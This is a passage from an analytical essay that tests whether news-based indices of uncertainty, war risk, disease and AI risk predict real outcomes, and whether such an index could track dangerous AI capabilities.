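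Other results are weaker. A specialised index of uncertainty about national security did not detectably predict investment by defence firms, although the equivalent indices for health care and financial regulation did predict investment in their industries. None of the three predicted employment. Baker and colleagues also tested sales, which uncertainty should affect less in the short run, and found no significant effect. The estimate was −0.128 with a standard error of 0.096, so an effect as large as the one on employment (−0.213) is still possible.

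### What follows a rise in the index

The comparison between firms can't show how much the whole economy suffers, so Baker and colleagues used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that forecasts each of several variables from the recent past of all of them. Their main version uses the previous three months of five variables: the EPU index, share prices, the Federal Reserve's interest rate, employment and industrial production.

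Suppose the equations forecast an EPU reading of 110 for March and the actual reading is 130. The extra 20 points are a surprise, and the equations show what usually happens to employment and production after a surprise of that size. Baker and colleagues assume that a surprise in the index can affect the other variables within the same month, but not the reverse. This is a strong assumption, because a stock-market crash on the 10th will be in the newspapers on the 11th and can move that month's index. They tried several other set-ups, including one with the order reversed, and found the same general pattern.

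After an unexpected 90-point rise in the index, equal to the increase from its 2005–06 average to its 2011–12 average, industrial production in the model falls by up to 1.1% and employment by up to 0.35%. In a similar model with quarterly data, investment falls by about 6%. Across 12 countries, industrial production falls by about 1% and unemployment rises by about a quarter of a percentage point.

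Baker and colleagues offer three interpretations. Policy uncertainty may itself make firms cut back. Bad news from elsewhere may raise policy uncertainty, which then makes the damage worse. Or policy uncertainty may have no effect, and the index may simply summarise bad news that the other variables miss. They think the last of these is hard to reconcile with the results for individual firms, but they call causal inference from such models "extremely challenging". In the abstract of their 2015 working paper, they wrote that policy uncertainty "raises" share-price volatility and "reduces" investment, but in the abstract of the 2016 article they used the more careful "is associated with".

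Public mood accounts for much of the effect. The EPU index has a correlation of −0.742 with the University of Michigan's survey of consumer sentiment, stronger than its correlation with the VIX. Adding the survey to the model cuts the estimated fall in industrial production by about a third or a half, depending on which series comes first in the equations.

On the GPR index's website, Caldara and Iacoviello report that higher geopolitical risk also comes before lower investment, share prices and employment. They report that it is associated with a higher probability of economic disasters and a greater chance of very bad outcomes for the world economy. These disasters are economic collapses, so the finding is not evidence that the index predicts wars.

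The effect is moderate. *Costs of Rising Uncertainty* (Londono, Ma and Wilson, 2025) surveys such estimates and reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in the GPR index is followed by a fall in investment that peaks at about 0.8% after one year and disappears within two. In the paper's own comparison, using data from 1985 onward, the GPR index had a smaller and shorter effect than the EPU index.

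### Forecasts of months the model has not seen

A model can fit past data well by picking up chance patterns that won't recur. An out-of-sample test guards against this by fitting the model to data up to a certain date and then forecasting later months.

Rogers and Xu (2019), in *How Well Does Economic Uncertainty Forecast Economic Activity?*, tested whether uncertainty measures help to forecast 128 monthly US economic and financial series. They started with a standard forecasting model that already summarises a large amount of economic data, added one measure at a time, and counted how many series each measure helped to forecast between 2000 and 2018.

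| Measure added | One month ahead | Three months ahead | Twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPU index | 35 | 44 | 45 |
| VIX | 38 | 29 | 28 |
| Macroeconomic uncertainty | 56 | 54 | 35 |
| Excess bond premium | 48 | 45 | 50 |

At the 10% significance level that Rogers and Xu used, about 13 series would pass by chance. That figure is rough because the series overlap, but the EPU index does seem to have some predictive power.

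Credit markets contain much of the same information. The excess bond premium is the extra interest that investors demand on company bonds beyond what the risk of default explains. Once Rogers and Xu included it along with an index of financial conditions, the EPU index added nothing significant to predictions of employment, unemployment or manufacturing output for 1990–2018. (These regressions were fitted to the whole period, so they are not out-of-sample tests.)

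The result also depends on the years studied. For 1985–2007, the EPU index predicted well and largely displaced the credit measures as predictors over one and three months. After 2008, it did worse. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Effects for Forecasting Future Real Economic Activity* similarly reports that the index improved forecasts before the financial crisis, but that interest rates and share returns helped more during and after it. If a relationship can fade after more than twenty years, a good result from two or three years of AI news would be a weak basis for trusting an index.

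News indices have an advantage because newspapers do not revise what they have printed. Macroeconomic uncertainty does well in the table partly because researchers calculate it from the full data set, including later revisions. When Xu and Rogers (2025), in *How Well Does Uncertainty Forecast Economic Activity?*, rebuilt it using only the data available at the time, it forecast about as well as the EPU index.

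Recent work is more favourable to uncertainty measures as a group, at least for predicting bad times. Hathhorn, Jackson and Owyang (2026), in *Does Uncertainty Really Predict Recessions?*, find that these measures improve real-time recession forecasts beyond what financial variables achieve. *Does economic uncertainty predict real activity in real time?* (2025) tests 15 measures and finds that they help predict the worst outcomes. It also reduces the 15 to two underlying factors, one of which reflects consumer and media confidence and stays high after recessions end. An AI-danger index that followed the same pattern would stay high for a while after a scare had passed.

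### High policy uncertainty and calm markets

In late 2016 and 2017, the EPU index was high while the VIX was extremely low. Pastor and Veronesi suggested that political signals had become less precise, especially after the November 2016 election. If investors can't tell whether a president's statement will become policy, they react less to it, so share prices may stay stable even when policy is very uncertain. *High policy uncertainty and low implied market volatility* (Białkowski, Dang and Wei, 2022) finds that the link between the two measures also weakens when investors disagree and when share prices are doing exceptionally well. The gap in late 2016 and 2017 may help explain why Rogers and Xu found a correlation of 0.41 between the two measures for 1990–2018, well below the original 0.58.

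*Financial market volatility and economic policy uncertainty* (Martorana and Mistak, 2025) shows that EPU indices and expected stock volatility diverged again in the autumn of 2024. EPU indices surged in both the United States and the euro area, while expected volatility stayed low and jumped only when the US government announced new tariffs on 2 April 2025.

Other measures also differed from the newspaper indices. *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (Ahir, Bloom and Furceri, 2025) compares news-based measures with those from markets and business surveys. Sydney Ludvigson's *Uncertainty Data* gives updated figures for macroeconomic and financial uncertainty. The table also includes Londono and colleagues' figure for the EPU index.

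| Measure | First half of 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EPU index | a record in mid-April, 8.3 standard deviations above its average | Londono and colleagues |
| VIX | 32 in April, not a large jump by past standards | Ahir and colleagues |
| Survey of almost 1,000 US businesses about their sales forecasts | no surge through June | Ahir and colleagues |
| Macroeconomic uncertainty | down 0.6% from December to June | Sydney Ludvigson |
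| Financial uncertainty | down 10.3% from December to June | Sydney Ludvigson |

Bloom helped create the EPU index, but he and his co-authors think text-based measures may have been too high because the media paid so much attention to political turmoil in the United States. They also note that market and survey measures cover only the near future and may miss longer-term worries. They conclude that uncertainty had risen, but by less than newspaper coverage suggested.

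Martorana and Mistak's results are more favorable to the index. Using German data, they find that the gap is more likely when share prices have risen in most of the previous six months. On this view, investors were too optimistic to react until April, and the concern about tariffs in newspapers was justified. But investor optimism doesn't explain why the business survey's measure of uncertainty stayed flat in 2025, though it had roughly doubled during the pandemic.

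The disagreement was partial and continued past 2025. Econbrowser's *The Year (and 2 months) of Living Dangerously* (2026) shows that share and oil price volatility and the news indices were all higher from January 2025 onward. The CFA Institute notes that the US EPU index has been consistently high since 2020, while the VIX has not. An International Monetary Fund note republished by interest.co.nz describes a month when policy uncertainty reached a record but the Fund's index of economic sentiment was fairly upbeat.

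It is hard to tell from the economy's later performance which measure was right. Econbrowser's *Taking Economic Policy Uncertainty Seriously* starts from a published estimate that a 90-point rise in the EPU index lowers employment by almost 2% after a year. The index rose from an average of 136 in 2016–2024 to 430 in 2025, so if the effect grows in proportion, employment would be up to 6% lower. Baker and colleagues' estimate of 0.35% for the same 90 points would make it only about 1.1% lower. US employment did not fall by close to 6% in 2025, but a 1% shortfall from its earlier trend is much harder to rule out.

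A healthy economy wouldn't prove that the newspapers had exaggerated, either. Uncertainty might have been as high as they suggested but had less effect than in the past, or something else might have kept investment up. The International Chamber of Commerce's *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment* estimates that policy uncertainty reduced business investment by US$202 billion in 2025. That figure compares actual investment with a model's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so it depends on an assumed effect of uncertainty and can't confirm that effect.

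### Why predicting investment is not measuring a danger

Suppose that an AI-danger index did well on all these tests, and that whenever it rose, banks postponed new online services and spent more on security. This wouldn't prove that the index measures how close AI systems are to being able to break into banks. Three invented cases show why.

| Case | Can the AI system break in? | News coverage | What banks do |
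|---|---|---|---|
| Real ability, widely reported | yes | heavy | postpone and protect |
| Faked demonstration, widely believed | no | heavy | postpone and protect |
| Real ability, kept secret | yes | none | carry on as before |

The index correctly predicts the banks' behaviour in all three cases but is wrong about the AI system in two of them. More data on banks would not help, because bankers react to what they have heard, much of it from the news.

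This matters much less to economists, because they want to predict investment, which mistaken fears can also depress. In the original text of their F&D Magazine article (2025), Ahir and colleagues write that it is uncertainty "in the minds of executives" that influences hiring and investment. In Keith and colleagues' causal diagram, this is the route through public perception. If much of the effect took that route, we would expect the large overlap that exists between the EPU index and consumer sentiment.

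The firm-level results make it unlikely that the EPU index measures only general gloom, since firms that sell to the government react more. But they do not remove the problem. Managers at those firms also have more reason to follow news about government budgets, so a false report would worry them more than it would worry other managers. Similarly, an AI-danger index might predict security spending better at banks than at bakeries. This would show that bankers are more afraid of AI hacking, but not whether their fear is justified.

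If an index predicts an outcome, that is some evidence that the index is more than noise. It shows little about AI capabilities unless fear alone could not have produced the outcome. Fear alone could change investment, hiring and share prices, but it could not get an AI system into a test network.

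## News text tested against wars, epidemics and deaths that were counted

Researchers and governments count battle deaths, flu cases and causes of death, so a forecast of one of these from news text can be checked against the count. A reading of the EPU index can't be checked this way, because nobody can count policy uncertainty.

### A century of wars

In *Early warning signals for war in the news*, Chadefaux (2014) built a weekly index of the risk of war from a century of newspaper articles and compared it with all of the more than 200 wars recorded since 1900. Articles about conflict became much more common before wars began. Using only information available at the time, he could predict the start of a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence. The index improved predictions more than a year before wars between countries and six months before civil wars.

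This test includes every war on the list and shows how many alarms were false, which a chart with labelled peaks does not. In an earlier conference abstract with the same title, Chadefaux reported that the method forecast over 70% of large wars, with false alarms in 16% of observations. Across the 166 countries he studied, that false-alarm rate would put about 27 countries wrongly on alert in a typical week, while only about two wars a year began. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the wars.

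### Renewed violence and first outbreaks

A country that has just stopped fighting is far more likely to see violence next month than one that has been peaceful for decades, so conflict history helps predict violence even without news. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) measured how much news improves on predictions from that history.

Mueller and Rauh collected more than four million articles about some 190 countries from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist* and two news services. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to calculate the share of each country's monthly news devoted to each of 30 topics. A random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, then estimated the chance that violence would start the following month. They counted any battle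 death after a month without one as an outbreak, which gave them 2,112 outbreaks in about 56,000 country-months. For each month from February 2005 to August 2020, they retrained the model using only earlier data and then made the forecast.

The risk of renewed violence is close to 40% just after fighting stops. After two years it is about 0.5% a month, and after ten years it is 0.2%. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous episode, so a model can score well overall without ever predicting an outbreak in a peaceful country. Mueller and Rauh therefore separately scored outbreaks that followed at least ten years without a battle death. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random month before an outbreak than to a random month not followed by one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

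| Information in the model | All outbreaks | Outbreaks after ten peaceful years |
|---|---|---|
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Time since past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

For outbreaks in general, text from four million articles does not detectably improve predictions based on three numbers: the months since the last battle death, since the last month with 50 deaths, and since the last month with 500. Text alone becomes the better predictor about 30 months after the last conflict. After ten peaceful years, the three numbers are almost useless and all the predictive power comes from the text. The text score of 0.79 for these outbreaks is less certain than the other text score, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.86, because few outbreaks follow such a long peace.

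The right-hand column seems only partly encouraging for an AI-danger index. Dangerous AI capabilities resemble those cases in having little history, but news from a peaceful country was informative only because the model had been trained on outbreaks elsewhere. Some of the patterns it found were not obvious. Newspapers write almost twice as much about terrorism before an outbreak in a long-peaceful country, but less about trade, transport and the economy. An index that counts only words for danger, as the GPR index does, would miss this decline. Mueller and Rauh could find out which topics mattered because they had a record of outbreaks to check them against.

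An AUC of 0.79 can also coexist with many false alarms. Suppose a model warns before 60% of outbreaks and gives false warnings in 20% of the other months. If the monthly risk of an outbreak is 0.2%, 10,000 country-months contain 20 outbreaks. The model would catch 12 of them and give 1,996 false warnings, so 0.6% of its warnings would be correct. That is three times better than picking months at random, but a government could hardly send mediators in response to all 2,008 warnings.

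### ConflictForecast and VIEWS

Mueller and Rauh's method now runs as a public service, ConflictForecast, which covers more than 170 countries and publishes new forecasts every month. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) evaluates its performance from 2010 to 2023. The main test is how well it predicts whether a country will pass 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in any month of the coming year. Precision is the share of warnings that come true, and recall is the share of outbreaks that had a warning.

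A model that combines news text with conflict history keeps precision above 80% at a recall of just over 50%. For every 100 cases that deserved a warning, it would catch about 50 and raise about 12 false alarms. For outbreaks after more than five years of peace, precision is about 20% at a recall of 20%, so for every 100 such cases the model would catch 20, miss 80 and raise about 80 false alarms. That precision is still well above chance, because only a few per cent of forecasts made after that much peace are followed by an outbreak.

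The service also forecasts whether violence will move to a higher or lower level over the next three months. The text-only version correctly classified 82% of 1,345 escalations, compared with 71% for the version that also used past violence. But it correctly classified only 52% of the 21,344 cases without an escalation or de-escalation, compared with 87%. Using text alone therefore identified about 150 more escalations but misclassified about 7,500 more steady cases. Mueller and colleagues recommend the combined model for average performance and the text model for people who want to spot unlikely shocks. That advice is reasonable if those people have the resources to investigate many false alarms.

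Most of these scores come from forecasts that the researchers reconstructed afterwards, using only data from before each forecast date. They chose some of the model's settings by how well they worked in the first years of the test period, so the early scores may be slightly too high. Accuracy did not decline in later years, even during the pandemic, which suggests any such bias is small. ConflictForecast leaves out invasions of one country by another, so its record can't show whether news gives warning of a war like the one in Ukraine.

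The other leading system is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. VIEWS has organised two forecasting contests. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, report that most models in the first contest did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change in the number of deaths. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

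In the second contest, 13 teams submitted forecasts in June 2024 of the deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Since the deaths had not happened, nobody could adjust a model to fit them. The teams had to give a range of outcomes with probabilities, because a single expected figure can hide the danger. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2, but they require different preparations. An AI-danger index would have the same weakness if it reduced a small chance of catastrophe and a large chance of minor harm to one number.

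The ConflictForecast team entered a model that used conflict history and 15 news topics. As of February 2025, PRIO reported that the organisers' own benchmark, Conflictology, was ahead of every entry for both countries and smaller areas. Conflictology treats a place's recent death counts as the range of what may happen next. The news-based model wasn't among the two closest entries at country level. Most deaths in any given year occur in wars already under way, and a ranking based on death counts mainly rewards forecasting those wars accurately, so this result doesn't show that news is useless for predicting first outbreaks.

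Other work finds that forecasts based only on past violence are hard to improve on. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the locations and dates of earlier violence. It outperforms the 2020 VIEWS model, which uses many more inputs, on the main accuracy measure for all three types of violence tested. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) explains that forecasting systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will start. Judging how close a danger is requires predicting the timing, but factors such as poverty and weak institutions change too slowly to explain why fighting begins in March and not in October.

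News can help with timing because it changes every day, but no method of analysing it is clearly best. Walterskirchen (2026), in *Text as Data for Crisis-Early Warning*, compares word lists, sentiment scores, topic models and a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The paper concludes that researchers should consider several methods, depending on their texts and other predictors.

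The death counts also depend partly on the news. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that conflict datasets rely mostly on news reports, which are reasonably accurate about the events they cover, but it is often hard to tell how much violence goes unreported. If reporters can't reach a province, its deaths may be missing from both the articles and the death counts, and a forecast of peace there would then seem correct.

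PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for planning, but that PRIO rarely learns how. This use is therefore not evidence that the forecasts have prevented any violence.

### Google Flu Trends and outbreak monitors

Google Flu Trends used search queries instead of news, but it is the best-known case of a text signal that worked well and then failed. Ginsberg and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2009. They started with about 50 million common queries and chose the 45 that best tracked the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports each week. The model was very simple:

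logit(share of visits) = a + b × logit(share of searches)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to past flu seasons. On later data not used for fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures across nine US regions. The estimates were available within about a day, while the CDC's figures took one to two weeks.

Within months, the model greatly underestimated the first wave of the H1N1 flu pandemic, which came in the spring of 2009, outside the usual flu season. Google revised the model that autumn, and it then began to overestimate. Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, its peak estimate was about twice the official figure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

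Several explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true. With 50 million queries to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, some queries were bound to fit by accident or because they were also seasonal. The team had noticed that searches for high-school basketball rose and fell with flu, since both peak in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which could increase flu queries without more people being ill. Google's explanation for 2012–13 was that heavy news coverage of a severe season had led healthy people to search for flu. If so, the model was partly measuring public concern, which is the H\* in Keith and colleagues' diagram.

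As with armed conflict, simply projecting recent figures forward worked well. Lazer and colleagues showed that doing this with CDC figures a few weeks old gave better estimates than Google's model. Combining the two was better still, so the searches did contain some information. In 2015, Yang, Santillana and Kou published a model that combined searches with recent official figures and reweighted each query every week. It was much more accurate than Google Flu Trends, but this correction works only because the CDC keeps publishing new figures.

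News-based outbreak monitors look for the first reports of an unusual illness instead of estimating how many people are ill. According to Heymann and Rodier (2001), the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, an early Canadian system that scans news, was the first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks that the World Health Organization (WHO) verified between July 1998 and August 2001. That figure is a kind of recall, and it shows that local news often covers outbreaks before they are officially reported to the WHO.

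HealthMap, a similar service from Boston Children's Hospital, flagged a "mystery" haemorrhagic fever in Guinea on 14 March 2014, nine days before the WHO announced an outbreak of Ebola. But as the data researcher Kalev Leetaru pointed out, Guinea's health ministry had discussed the outbreak in public the day before HealthMap's alert. The first known patient had fallen ill months earlier, in December 2013.

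Late on 30 December 2019, HealthMap issued an automated alert about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, about six days before the WHO's first public outbreak notice. Doctors there had been seeing patients for weeks, and the alert followed the leak of a notice from the city's health authorities. HealthMap rated the alert's seriousness at three out of five, so the alert did not distinguish what became the Covid-19 pandemic from many outbreaks that stayed small.

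Lead times like these mean little without the number of false alarms. Outbreak monitoring can tolerate many false alarms because people check the alerts. The WHO's current system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, gathers articles automatically, but analysts decide which ones to pursue and health officials then try to confirm them. An AI-danger index that simply added up the alerts and published the total would lack this checking. News might therefore be more useful for helping investigators choose which AI systems to test than for producing a number.

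### Coverage compared with causes of death

Researchers can use death certificates to compare how much newspapers write about each cause of death with how many people it kills. Combs and Slovic did this in 1979 for two local American newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. Diseases also killed about 100 times as many people as murder, yet murder got about three times as many articles. The two papers exaggerated and neglected much the same causes. Newspapers can therefore agree with each other and still share a large bias, so the 0.92 correlation between the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the EPU index does not rule one out.

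The website Our World in Data found the same pattern in 2025, when it compared US deaths in 2023 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from the 15 causes it examined but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage.

The amount of coverage therefore does not show which of two dangers is greater. If newspapers printed twice as many articles about AI-assisted cyberattacks as about AI-assisted bioweapons, that would not mean the cyberattacks were twice as close, likely or harmful. Newspapers might have more cyberattacks to write about, or better sources in the industry.

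Changes in the coverage of one danger could still be informative. Suppose murder's share of news coverage is always 50 times its share of deaths. An index of murder coverage would rise by 20% whenever murder's share of deaths rose by 20%. Setting the index's base-period average to 100 removes the constant factor of 50. Economists who use the EPU index make a similar assumption when they study its changes and ignore its level.

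But that factor doesn't always stay constant. In *The Culture of Fear* (1999), the sociologist Barry Glassner reports that murder stories on US network news increased by 600% between 1990 and 1998, excluding the O. J. Simpson case, while the murder rate fell. An index based on the number of stories would have wrongly shown murder rising, and only police and death records could have revealed the mistake.

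So an AI-danger index could still work if newspapers always exaggerated by the same amount, but not if that amount changed. Such a change is likely because AI has gone from a specialist subject to front-page news in a few years. More reporters now cover AI, and they may write several articles about a result that would once have received none.

### Which of the conditions hold for AI

Text signals have worked best for hazards with many past cases. Mueller and Rauh had 2,112 outbreaks to learn from, but Astra reaching the Critical cyber threshold is a single event, so even a perfect match between it and the news could easily be luck.

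Someone building an AI-danger index could get more cases by counting smaller events, as Mueller and Rauh did when they treated a single death as an outbreak. For AI, a case might be the first time a model solves a particular hacking exercise. But an index that predicted such small steps might not predict the ability to break into hardened systems. Mueller and Rauh had enough large outbreaks to check for this problem, and their model did about as well on outbreaks with at least 50 deaths. There aren't yet enough large advances in dangerous AI capabilities to run the same check.

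The outcome also has to be recorded quickly. The conflict data that ConflictForecast uses arrive within about a month, and the CDC's flu figures within two weeks. Test scores for a released AI model can appear just as fast, but a company may keep a model private for months without publishing what it can do. If an index correctly rose because reporters had heard rumours of such a model, researchers would have no record of the model's abilities and would count the rise as a false alarm.

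AI partly meets one condition, that of having visible precursors. Before fighting starts, armed groups make threats, governments arrest opponents and businesses leave, and reporters can write about these events. AI has public precursors too, including new models, published test results and orders for computer chips. The rise in OpenAI's capture-the-flag score from 27% to 76% in 2025 was a visible sign of progress in hacking. But the last step may happen entirely inside a company. Before OpenAI announced its result for Astra, most reporters could judge only by earlier models. In this respect, AI is more like the 11 September plot than the Russian troop build-up near Ukraine.

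Finally, the successful systems get regular corrections. ConflictForecast retrains its model each month on the latest deaths, and the improved flu models adjust to each week's official figures. Correcting an AI-danger index would require new measurements of what AI systems can do. Relabelling articles every month would not show whether 50 articles a week still meant what they had meant a year earlier. Google Flu Trends ran too high for about two years even though the CDC published a figure to check it against every week.

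## What existing news measures of AI risk pick up

Several researchers have built numerical measures from news about AI risk, though not to judge how close a dangerous capability is. The measure most like an AI-danger index comes from finance. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) uses the *Wall Street Journal* to build daily series for different kinds of AI risk and tests whether investors earn more on shares that are sensitive to such news.

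### From 387,051 articles to four series

Shen started with the 387,051 articles that the newspaper published from 2016 to 2025 and kept those with at least one term from each of two lists. The first list has 33 AI terms, such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake". "AI" counts only in capitals, to exclude the surname "Ai", and "LLM" is not on the list because it is also a law degree. The second list has 139 forms of 22 words, including "risk", "threat", "crisis", "worry" and "doubt". This left 7,787 articles, or 2%. The yearly share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, a 25-fold increase.

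Much of that increase could have occurred without more writing about AI risk, because words like "risk" and "doubt" are common in a business newspaper. Suppose half of all articles contain one of the 139 forms, whatever their subject. If the share of articles mentioning AI grew from 0.6% to 15%, the share matching both lists would grow from 0.3% to 7.5%, even if no article connected AI with risk.

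Shen did check for accidental matches, but by topic rather than by year. Shen used a topic model, as Mueller and Rauh did with conflict news, to identify 18 topics in the 7,787 articles. The model described each article as a mixture of these topics, for example 70% one and 30% another. Shen then reviewed the 20 most typical articles for each topic. An article was relevant if its title clearly named a harm from AI or if at least one full paragraph explained one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol applied the same rule as a second reader, and Shen settled the disagreements. Shen kept the 14 topics that had at least 5 relevant articles out of 20. The other four had 3, 1, 3 and 0.

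Across all 18 topics, 165 of the 360 articles (46%) were relevant. This suggests that accidental matches were common, but it isn't an estimate of the search's precision, because the articles were the most typical of each topic and not a random sample. One accidental match was a report on Harvard's endowment that mentioned government threats to university funding and, separately, MIT's interest in beneficial uses of AI.

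The next step gave the topics risk labels. Shen took these from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which *The AI risk repository* presents as a way to merge many overlapping lists of AI risks into one. It has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
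- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Shen used a language model to convert each topic's 50 most typical words and each subdomain's definition into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Shen then measured how similar each topic was to each definition, compared that with the similarity of 5,000 random sets of equally common words, and turned the results into weights that add up to 100% for each topic. The table shows some of these weights.

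| Some of the topic's top words | Relevant articles out of 20 | Where the topic's weight went |
|---|---|---|
| google, human, model, chatgpt | 18 | malicious actors 71%, privacy and security 29% |
| trump, president, tiktok, election | 11 | misinformation 36%, socioeconomic harm 34%, malicious actors 30% |
| data, security, cybersecurity | 11 | privacy and security 100% |
| military, drone, russia, ukraine | 8 | malicious actors 100% |
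| student, school, fund, university | 5 | malicious actors 100% |
| analyst, market, share, growth | 0 | dropped |

Shen calculates a domain's daily value by multiplying each article's topic shares by these weights and adding up the results for the day's articles. Suppose an article about an AI system that found flaws in banking software is 60% the first topic in the table, 30% the cybersecurity topic and 10% the dropped one. It adds 0.47 to the privacy and security series (0.6 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 1) and 0.43 to the malicious actors series (0.6 × 0.71). Shen doesn't divide by the number of articles in that day's newspaper, so a day with more articles can raise every series.

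The student topic's label describes its articles poorly. The topic probably matched "malicious actors" because one subdomain's definition mentions cheating and plagiarism in education. Only 5 of its 20 most typical articles were about AI risk, but the other 15 still count because Shen removed irrelevant topics, not individual articles. The report on Harvard's endowment shares this topic's vocabulary, so it probably raised the series for malicious use of AI.

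### Why there is no series for AI safety

Only four domains received any weight: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, and socioeconomic harm. Discrimination, human–computer interaction and AI system safety received none from any topic, so the method produced no series for them.

Shen's appendix lists "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" as a subdomain of AI system safety. Its definition covers weapons development, cyber-offence and AI development, which closely match the three kinds of capability that OpenAI tracks. An AI-danger index would need to measure this subdomain, but Shen's method did not capture it. The use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons is a separate subdomain under malicious actors, a domain that does have a series. That series covers what people do with AI rather than what AI systems can do. Its label is also unreliable, because the cybersecurity topic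 gave all its weight to privacy and security, so news of AI-assisted hacking would partly raise the privacy and security series instead.

Despite the zero, the newspaper did mention extreme risks. One of the articles that Shen marked as relevant reports a leading AI scientist's continuing fear of human extinction. But the labels apply to topics rather than individual articles, and articles about extinction are too rare to form one of the 18 topics. They become part of a larger topic, perhaps the one with "google", "human" and "model", and their weight counts under that topic's label.

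The formula for the weights makes this worse. Scores are measured in standard deviations of the random comparison, and any subdomain that scores at least 1.0 below the topic's best match gets zero weight. If a topic scores 3.0 for cyberattacks, 2.6 for privacy and 1.9 for dangerous capabilities, the weights are 70%, 30% and 0%, even though all three scores are well above chance. Shen chose this formula to keep the labels easy to interpret, and ten of the 14 topics had all their weight in a single domain. A different formula applied to the same articles might have produced a safety series, though one made of the same broad topics.

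A domain without a series can't be tested against share prices. This matters little for Shen's own question, because Shen had already argued that AI failures mostly affect individual firms and were unlikely to matter for the whole market.

### A "misinformation" series about politics

To test the four series, Shen took the unexpected part of each day's change and estimated how strongly each company's shares had moved with it over the previous three months. The shares most sensitive to the misinformation series later earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive ones, after allowing for standard explanations of returns. In a second set of tests, the misinformation series had a statistically significant effect in all 30 versions, while the other three series had no significant effect in any of them.

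This result warrants some caution. When Shen sorted the shares, the gap in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups was 0.092. The next month it was 0.004, so most of the measured sensitivity was probably noise. The unadjusted difference in returns, 0.43% a month, was also not statistically significant.

If the result holds, it mostly reflects coverage of politics. All the weight for misinformation came from the topic with "trump", "president", "tiktok" and "election", so the misinformation series is that topic's coverage multiplied by 0.36. The same topic had a weight of 0.34 for socioeconomic harm and 0.30 for malicious actors. Multiplying a series by a constant doesn't change the result of a test like this one, so coverage of politics and AI would have earned the same returns under any of the three names.

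The largest peaks since 2021 mostly coincide with government action and promises by companies, including the passage of the European Union's AI Act, a White House executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI safety by 28 countries and the European Union. The series jumped in late 2023, when governments had just announced measures against AI risks, but a reader might have mistaken the jump for a sign that AI-generated falsehoods were spreading.

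Shen recognises this and treats a rise in the series as good news, since it tends to mean clearer rules and less uncertainty about policy. But this interpretation comes from labelling the peaks afterwards, and a new law can also leave companies less sure of what they may do. The correlation between the series and changes in the daily EPU index has the negative sign that Shen's interpretation predicts, but at −0.045 it is close to zero.

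A series with the wrong name can still predict returns, and investors may well care about AI regulation. A misleading name would be much more harmful in an AI-danger index, because readers would rely on it to know what had become more dangerous. A yearly human audit of each series would reveal misleading names.

### The same seven labels, applied to single articles

When a language model labels articles one at a time, the AI safety domain is no longer empty. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, applied an earlier version of the same repository to 31,252 online articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o summarised every harm that each article attributed to AI, producing 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles, and then assigned each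 summary to a domain. It scored 0.90 on F1 when compared with 300 hand-labelled summaries. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 when both are perfect.

By this method, 20.0% of the American articles covered AI system safety, failures and limitations. The comparison with Shen isn't exact because the newspapers and years differ, but the choice of newspapers alone can't explain a gap between a fifth and nothing.

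That 20% still doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, because the domain also includes AI systems that don't work well enough. Stories about a chatbot that gives wrong answers and stories about a system powerful enough to threaten humanity both raise the figure. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning American outlets concentrated on failures, such as how easily people can get around ChatGPT's safeguards, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm and extinction. A rise in the figure could mean that AI had become more capable or that it was failing more often.

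The label "malicious actors" also covers very different stories. It applied to 43.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets, which wrote about governments using AI to promote left-wing views, and to 36.2% in left-leaning outlets, which wrote about AI spreading far-right content. Very few articles mentioned AI that could advise terrorists on biological weapons. An index based on this label would mostly track arguments about political bias.

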